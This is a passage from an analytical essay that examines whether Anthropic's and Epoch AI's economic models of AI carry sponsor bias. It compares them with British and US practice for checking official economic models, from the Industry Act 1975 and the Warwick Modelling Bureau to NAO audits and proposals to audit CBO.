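The choices do not all make AI look more powerful. The fifth, which is the most striking, makes it look less powerful. An earlier Anthropic study of conversations with Claude implied that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they use it for. Korinek and colleagues instead started from gains of 35–57%, which are closer to the results of field trials. Using the Claude figure would have roughly tripled the direct productivity gain in the substantial scenario.

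Four of the six choices make workers' prospects look better. If each choice were equally likely to make them look better or worse, four or more would make them look better about a third of the time, so the count is weak evidence of a slant. Someone else might also pick a different six. They might include, for example, Korinek and colleagues' assumption in the extreme scenario that AI creates no new tasks for people, which makes workers' prospects look worse.

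The capital default deserves the most scrutiny. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors worldwide finance computing power, which can be added within a year or two. That argument is reasonable, but an AI company would also be inclined to accept it. With a value of 1, AI would lower average pay in the extreme scenario instead of raising it.

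This default has already entered the policy debate. Five days after the release, the economist Tabarrok (2026) praised the explicit assumptions in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* and quoted the finding that workers' total income barely changes in the extreme scenario. Tabarrok used it to argue that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income. The general point is true, but the finding would not hold with a capital value of 1, as the robustness checks in Anthropic's own paper show.

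The Explorer's estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026 comes from data on how people use Claude. Anthropic publishes summaries of this use, but outsiders can't reclassify the underlying conversations. The researchers chose the 2030 values separately, so a mistake in the 14% would change the path to 2030 more than the final gain in GDP.

It matters more for claims that rest directly on the usage data. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, repeated the estimate of 1.8 points of extra productivity growth a year to a Harvard audience in September 2026, after Anthropic had already roughly halved it. McCrory may have added the correction and the journalist may have left it out, but readers got the larger number.

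Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that growth as fast as in the extreme scenario would allow spending unimaginable today, and that "policymakers should get ready to spend". The Explorer has no taxes, so it can't show how much governments could spend. In the extreme scenario, nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. The federal government would collect about 3.7% of GDP in extra revenue if it taxed that income at 15%, the rate Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner assumed. Restoring office workers' lost income would take about 9% of GDP. Clark is right that there would be more money, but it would cover less than half of that amount unless Congress raised taxes on capital.

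Potlogea and Ho present Epoch AI's GATE model as support for much larger investment in AI, a conclusion that would please any AI company. But they also rejected the model's default path as extremely unlikely, which people promoting a sponsor's product don't usually do.

### Knowledge, commitments and inconvenient results

People with a stake in a subject often know the most about it. Anthropic can see which tasks people give to Claude and how often they hand over the work entirely, which no university economist can observe directly. Excluding AI companies from modelling would lose that knowledge. But knowing one industry well can also mislead. In *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026), the economist Ben Moll suggests that AI insiders expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy. He compares them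 to German industry insiders during the 2022 gas crisis, who expected far more damage than the country suffered. This bias can arise without any funding, and disclosing a funder would not reveal it.

Independent economists can have financial stakes too. Moll, one of the 18 outside economists who commented on a draft of the Explorer's paper, has bet $40,000 that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% in any single year before the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). In the Explorer's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in a year, which would put growth per person almost exactly at that threshold. But a bet is a better kind of stake than a sales target, because Moll wins money if he is right about the economy and gains nothing by persuading others of something false.

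A result that hurts its sponsor is usually more credible. Brown highlights the steep fall in workers' share of income in the extreme scenario, a finding an AI company would be unlikely to advertise. The scenario also contradicts the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that unemployment could reach 20% within one to five years. Even the extreme scenario reaches only 11.9% by 2030. Fortune (2026) had already reported that McCrory and Amodei disagreed in public about job losses. At Harvard, according to 赵, McCrory compared a tax on AI use, which an AI company would have to pay or pass on to its customers, to taxes on carbon or tobacco. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that his team tries to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests.

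These examples suggest that Anthropic's economists have some independence. They are weaker evidence than a similar admission from an oil company would be, because a forecast of huge disruption from AI also advertises AI. A firm may well buy AI after hearing that it can do most office work, whereas hearing that oil will flood coastal cities gives no one a reason to buy more of it.

### Evidence that would show capture

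The most direct evidence of a sponsor's influence is letters and drafts that show, for example, a sponsor vetoing publication or a number changing after a sponsor complained. Nothing like this has emerged about the Explorer or GATE. That is only mildly reassuring, since most of the ABARE letters took more than twenty years to become public. A result that a company calculated and never released would be even harder to find.

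Outsiders can look for other signs sooner. They could ask economists with no ties to AI companies to choose values for the Explorer's disputed parameters without seeing Anthropic's. Random differences between the two sets would suggest ordinary disagreement, but if nearly all the differences favored the company, that would suggest capture, even if each of Anthropic's choices had a respectable source. Outsiders could also check whether the range of scenarios leaves out the most plausible values, as the consultants' two prices for clean energy did.

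Revisions to the model are another test for bias. Anthropic says it has already changed the model in response to two criticisms from reviewers of the draft, one about the share of the gains that goes to owners of capital and the other about the pay of workers in the occupations AI affects most. Neither change would obviously make AI more popular. Several other criticisms remain open, including those about faster technological progress and the model's coarse picture of what displaced workers lose. If later versions address the criticism about technological progress but never the one about displaced workers, that would be a reason for suspicion. The policy framework offers a similar check, since a company that really uses its model to choose policies should sometimes recommend one that costs it money.

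## Who checks the modellers

Finding a biased default, or a formula that stops five rows too early, requires skill, time and access to the model's workings. Volunteers have sometimes had all three, and governments have tried to make checking more regular. Britain's government began half a century ago by giving the public a legal right to use its economic model.

### The Treasury's model, for a fee

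The *Industry Act 1975* required the Treasury to keep a computer model of the British economy and let members of the public make forecasts with it, using their own assumptions. They could do this during office hours for a reasonable fee. The Treasury also had to publish its own forecasts at least twice a year, with a margin of error where possible.

A less obvious duty was to publish, from time to time, the errors that would have remained in its forecasts even if every assumption had been right. This separates errors in the assumptions from errors in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model projects an 8% gain in output by 2030 if AI does 12% of all work. In 2030 AI does only 6%, and economists estimate that it has raised output by 2%. Rerunning the old model with 6% gives a gain of 4%. Of the six-point miss, four points came from the assumption about how much work AI would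 do and two from the model itself. Anyone who wants to do this for the Explorer will need a working copy of the version that Anthropic released in 2026.

In April 1976, according to Hansard (1976), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister Edmund Dell told the Labour MP Jeremy Bray that negotiations were under way with several computer bureaux to give the public access to the model on their machines. Three years later a new Conservative government had a chance to change what its officials called the "Bray" schedule. Battishill (1979), in *Industry Act Amendments*, reports that Sir Fred Atkinson, a senior Treasury official, had wondered about relieving ministers of "some of the discomforts of publishing forecasts" but thought it best to "let sleeping dogs lie", while the chancellor was less sure about leaving the duty alone. It stayed in law until the *Budget Responsibility and National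 Audit Act 2011* repealed it.

According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *OBR macroeconomic model*, the model behind today's official forecasts goes back to one the Treasury developed in 1970. The office publishes the current model in full for others to use. But it warns in *The macroeconomic model* that two forecasters using exactly the same model could produce very different forecasts, because each adds their own judgement.

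Nigel Lawson's time as a Treasury minister shows how much that judgement can matter. In 1980 the department's forecasters expected the worst downturn since the slump of 1929–31 and no fall in inflation. Lawson thought this absurd, and his memoirs describe several times when he substantially changed the in-house forecast, as John Whitley recounts in the Bank of England's *Economic models and policy making* (1997). Inflation then fell steeply. But a member of the public who paid to run the Treasury's model could not have reproduced a forecast that a minister had altered by hand.

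### Sixteen years of common tests

In September 1983 the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds academic research in Britain, set up the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau at the University of Warwick to compare models of the British economy. The Treasury and the Bank of England shared the cost of the wider modelling programme with the council. According to the University of Warwick's *More about the ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau*, every modelling group funded by the programme had to deposit its current model and data with the Bureau regularly. The Bureau's contract also covered the Treasury's model. The Bank of England and the firm Oxford Economic Forecasting occasionally volunteered theirs.

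In the basic test, the researchers ran each model as it stood, then ran it again with the same change, such as a change in government spending. The difference between the two runs was that model's estimate of the effect.

The hard part was keeping everything else the same. Suppose that two groups have identical models, and both raise government spending by £10 billion. One group holds interest rates fixed and finds that output rises by £11 billion. The other assumes that the central bank will raise interest rates, and gets £5 billion. A minister would see two models that disagree by a factor of two, when the only difference is an assumption that neither group may have thought worth mentioning. (The figures are invented.)

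The Bureau therefore imposed common rules. In *Comparative Properties of Models of the UK Economy*, Fisher, Tanna and colleagues (1989) ran six standard policy changes through five models and traced the remaining differences to how each model treated exchange rates, imports, consumer spending and the speed at which prices adjust. In the Bureau's last comparison, which has the same title, Church, Sault and colleagues (2000) gave five models the same rules for changing income tax and interest rates, so that policy in each model aimed for sound public finances and low inflation.

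Whitley, who worked at the Bureau from 1983 to 1992, says its research began to show that many of the disagreements came from how people ran the models. Many of the models were not fundamentally different, and statistical tests could settle many of the remaining disputes. Public models of AI need the same caution. In the Explorer, most of the output gain depends on the assumption about new capital, so a comparison with GATE that didn't state this assumption would mean very little.

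The Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau was fairly cheap to run. Its *Newsletter 39* (1999) lists twelve full-time researchers over sixteen years, which works out at three or four at any time, under a part-time director. One of the researchers later joined the US Congressional Budget Office, and three joined the Bank of England.

The Bureau closed on 30 September 1999 because its funders ended the programme that paid for it, after reducing their support over its four phases. The research council funded a new, broader programme on the economy instead. Nobody seems to have found fault with the Bureau's tests, but the models it tested had lost their standing. Whitley writes that they were expensive to maintain, that academics regarded modelling as second-rate work, and that politicians had stopped trusting the results after the forecasting failures of the 1970s. He suspects that the comparisons made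 the models easier to understand but may have confirmed policymakers' feeling that there were as many views as models. Whitley was explaining the Bank's move to a set of smaller models, so he had a reason to stress the failure of the large ones, but his worry is plausible. A good comparison of GATE, the Explorer and Penn Wharton's projection could leave a legislator better informed and less inclined to use any of them.

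The Economics Observatory's *Macroeconomic Modelling Review* points out that weather forecasters run many competing models on the same data and treat the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty, while many economists do not. An outside review by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, led Bank of England staff to start publishing technical papers on their models. The Bank's *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (2025) discusses four of these papers.

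### A rail contract and 962 models

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport picked a company to run trains on the West Coast main line, then cancelled the competition after a losing bidder went to court. Oldfield and Haig, in *Analytical modelling and UK government policy*, describe the case as a challenge to the department's analytical models. The bidder forced this scrutiny because it had a contract at stake, much as banks pressed the Federal Reserve to publish its models because their capital was at stake.

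That October the heads of the civil service asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to review how departments checked the models behind their policies. His *Review of quality assurance* (2013) made eight recommendations. According to *Lessons for the private sector*, by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the first was that every business-critical model should have appropriate checks on its inputs, methods and outputs. A model is business-critical, roughly, if a mistake in it could do serious financial, legal or other damage.

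Departments responded quickly at first, and some published lists of their models, as the Ministry of Defence did in *Business critical models* (2014). In 2014 government actuaries measured progress by reading the annual reports of the 19 departments in the review, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years*. This is an objective test of whether a department reports on its checks, but not of whether the checks are any good.

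The most useful evidence came from the National Audit Office, which is outside the departments. Its *Financial modelling in government* (2022), published nine years after Macpherson reported, counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers. The auditors looked for public information about 75 of them and found none for 45. If that sample was typical, the public could find nothing about nearly 600 of the registered models. Nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published registers. The government was using six different definitions of "business-critical", so the total of 962 depends on which definitions departments applied.

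Some checking happens in private. In a written answer republished on Parallel Parliament, the Treasury said that the government's internal auditors examine its business-critical models every twelve months and report their findings to a Treasury committee. Neither of the public AI models gets an annual check by people with full access. But legislators can't read the auditors' findings when deciding whether to trust a particular number.

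### An audit that both sides wanted

CBO chooses its own outside reviewers. The HEALTH Panel Act, a bill from two Republican members of the House, would give it a formal 15-member panel of health advisers. Demian Brady explains in *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers*, his testimony for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, that the chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's budget committee would each appoint three members, as would CBO's director. Republicans and Democrats would therefore always fill six seats each. The panel would meet once a year and report to Congress, and CBO would have to explain how it responded to the advice. That last duty may be the most valuable part, because outside comments do little good if nobody can see what CBO did with them.

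Some members wanted more than a panel, and at a hearing in September 2024 several suggested outside audits of CBO. Brady says these would examine its software, models and resources, but not individual estimates. In November 2025 the committee's chairman, Jodey Arrington, complained to CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, that in 50 years "we haven't had a single audit, other than financial audits", and asked to do one that year. Swagel agreed, according to the House Budget Committee. He added that the details would matter, since auditors would have to understand which things CBO does only because the law requires them.

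The hearing took place on 18 November, six weeks before the end of the year. CBO's answers to eight members' follow-up questions, published at the end of January, did not mention the audit. CBO did write a good deal about publishing models, and pointed out that outsiders can already rerun the code it uses to check the accuracy of its past projections, which is a modest kind of audit that doesn't need a committee's permission.

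The newsletter libertylensecon, which is critical of both CBO and JCT, argues that a single audit would achieve little and that Congress should appoint a permanent ombudsman. This official would work inside both agencies, make sure that they release their code and data, certify that they withhold only what the law protects, and report to Congress on what is delaying the rest. JCT, whose tax models are more closed than CBO's, would no longer escape scrutiny. But an ombudsman can confirm that an agency has published a file without finding the mistakes in it. The Australian ombudsman who investigated ABARE exposed what it charged for a seat on its committee but did not examine the model. The newsletter suggests that its ombudsman could eventually check important models, but that would take economists and programmers as well as investigators.

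To limit the cost, the newsletter would at first require replication packages only for regular reports and for bills above a certain size, perhaps 0.1% of GDP in a year, now about $30 billion. If aid cost as much per worker as it did under the old trade adjustment programme, a bill helping 3 million workers displaced by AI would fall below the threshold, and one helping 10 million would exceed it. So Congress could pass a sizeable AI bill without outsiders being able to rerun its score. The threshold could drop later, but a bill's novelty seems as good a reason to publish the workings as its size.

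The newsletter also recommends that the scorekeepers vary several assumptions together when they test an estimate. CBO mostly varies one at a time, which can hide a lot, as Acemoglu's productivity formula shows. The scorekeepers may not have time for the full exercise, so the newsletter suggests letting independent researchers do it with the published code.

Its other idea is a confidence rating, like the one Representative Smucker asked CBO about, for the main parts of each score. An estimate would rate low if CBO had never scored that kind of policy, if there was little data, or if analysts were still changing the model. The first bill to tax computing power would probably meet all three conditions, as would most later AI bills, so the rating would do little to help anyone choose between them.

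Unlike ordinary caveats, ratings can be checked, because estimates rated high should miss by less, on average, than estimates rated low. The newsletter would have the ombudsman do this checking. The checks depend on officials recording what a law did, which the tax service failed to do for its extra enforcement money. A separate bill, the CBO Scoring Accountability Act, would have CBO compare its original estimates for major laws with the outcomes.

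Finally, the newsletter's proposal would free up staff by dropping studies that outsiders could do just as well. Under that rule, CBO might never have written its 2024 report on AI, because any good university economist could have covered much of it.

### Reviewers for GATE and the Explorer

No law requires anyone to check a public model of AI, so the builders have invited reviewers themselves, in quite different ways.

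Epoch AI published reviews of GATE. One long report calls the model "an impressive achievement" and recommends publication in an economics journal. The reviewer's only real disagreement is with the idea that "digital workers" accumulate. The reviewer argues that algorithms and chips accumulate, while a copy of an AI model runs only when someone needs it. The suggestions for later work are more damaging to the results. GATE uses one fixed value for how easily tasks done by AI and tasks done by people can replace each other. An AI that now helps experienced staff by doing their routine work might later supervise or replace them, and the reviewer thinks that letting the value change could significantly alter the model's predictions. GATE also creates no new tasks for people as AI takes over old ones. And because a single planner decides everything, the model can't easily show the effects of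 taxes and subsidies, a gap the reviewer considers the easiest to fill.

The released version of GATE lets users imitate a research subsidy, which meets a small part of the last request, but the fixed value and the missing tasks remain.

Publishing the report also lets outsiders judge the reviewer. On its form, Epoch AI asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, advice on the graphs and a recommendation. It didn't ask the reviewer to run the code, and nothing in the report suggests that the reviewer did. The reviewer does complain that the main text never explains how the computer solves the model, which is the step most likely to hide a mistake. The reviewer also says that the curves on the web page are too jagged, and suggests smoothing them and adding a note to say so. That would be a bad idea, because a strange jump in a curve is one of the few signs of a failed calculation that an ordinary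 visitor can see.

Anthropic sent a draft of the Explorer's paper to 18 economists, named them all and said it had not asked them to endorse the conclusions. It summarised their comments in its own words. The two criticisms that led Anthropic to change the model, about owners of capital and about pay in the most affected occupations, account for most of the Explorer's unfavourable results for office workers.

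The most basic criticism that Anthropic lists as open is that occupations exposed to AI might grow. Whether they do depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the labour a task needs by 20%, the price falls by as much, and nothing else in the economy changes. With the Explorer's elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 12% more, and the number of people doing the task falls by about 11%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 40% more, and the number of people rises by about 12%. The page has no dial for the elasticity, so visitors who share this criticism can't enter a different value.

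Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Acting on both comments would narrow the range of scenarios from both ends. Anthropic published all three scenarios anyway and reported the disagreement, which is fair, but readers can't tell how many reviewers held each view or how strongly. The reviewers include Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect is among the smallest, and it would help to know which criticisms were his.

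The table sets these reviews beside the arrangements in Britain.

| Who checks | What they get | How often | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The British public, 1975–2011 | The Treasury's model, for a fee | At any time | Forecasts on other assumptions |
| The Warwick Bureau | Rival models and their data | Regularly for 16 years | The reasons why models disagreed |
| The UK government's internal auditors | The Treasury's business-critical models | Every year | Findings for a Treasury committee |
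| The National Audit Office | Registers and a sample of 75 models | One report, in 2022 | 45 models with nothing public |
| GATE's reviewers | The paper and the web page | Around publication | Published criticism, mostly still open |
| The Explorer's reviewers | A draft of the paper | Before publication | Two changes and a list of open points |

The reviewers of GATE and the Explorer are excellent economists, but they mostly read the work rather than running the models. Only the Bureau had several models on its own computers and could run them against each other. It got them because modelling groups needed the research council's grants. Congress has the same leverage over CBO because it funds the office, but no public funder has it over Anthropic, which would have to volunteer its code, as the Bank of England did.

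### Could AI do the checking?

Checking a model involves a lot of dull work, such as tidying code, installing old software, rerunning the code, and rebuilding the model from its paper when there is no code. CBO is short of staff time for this work. It now gives all its staff access to two AI platforms, which they use to write code and documentation, a large part of the work of publishing a model.

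Two members of the House asked CBO about an AI platform, trained on its data and models, that would give congressional offices quick, informal cost estimates. CBO had not considered the idea, and said the platform would need a team of engineers and safeguards to prevent leaks of confidential data. But such a platform would also produce more estimates without making it easier to see where they came from. Members who wanted better checking would do more good by asking for an AI that reads the models and reports possible errors.

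Researchers could test how well that works by planting errors in a published model and asking an AI agent to find them. They might drop a few rows from a formula, say, or apply a tax rate a year early. The errors would have to be new, because the agent may well have read about the famous ones. The researchers should count false alarms as well as catches. Suppose a model has 1,000 formulas, five of them wrong, and the agent catches four of the five but also flags 2% of the correct ones. A person would then have about 24 formulas to check instead of 1,000, and would find that only four of them were wrong. The fifth error would go unnoticed, and it might be the one that matters most.

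An AI company's own system should not be the only check on the company's economic models. If Claude found nothing wrong with the Explorer, sceptics would have good reason to want a rival's system to check it too. Anthropic has published all 44 equations, so they could do this without its permission.
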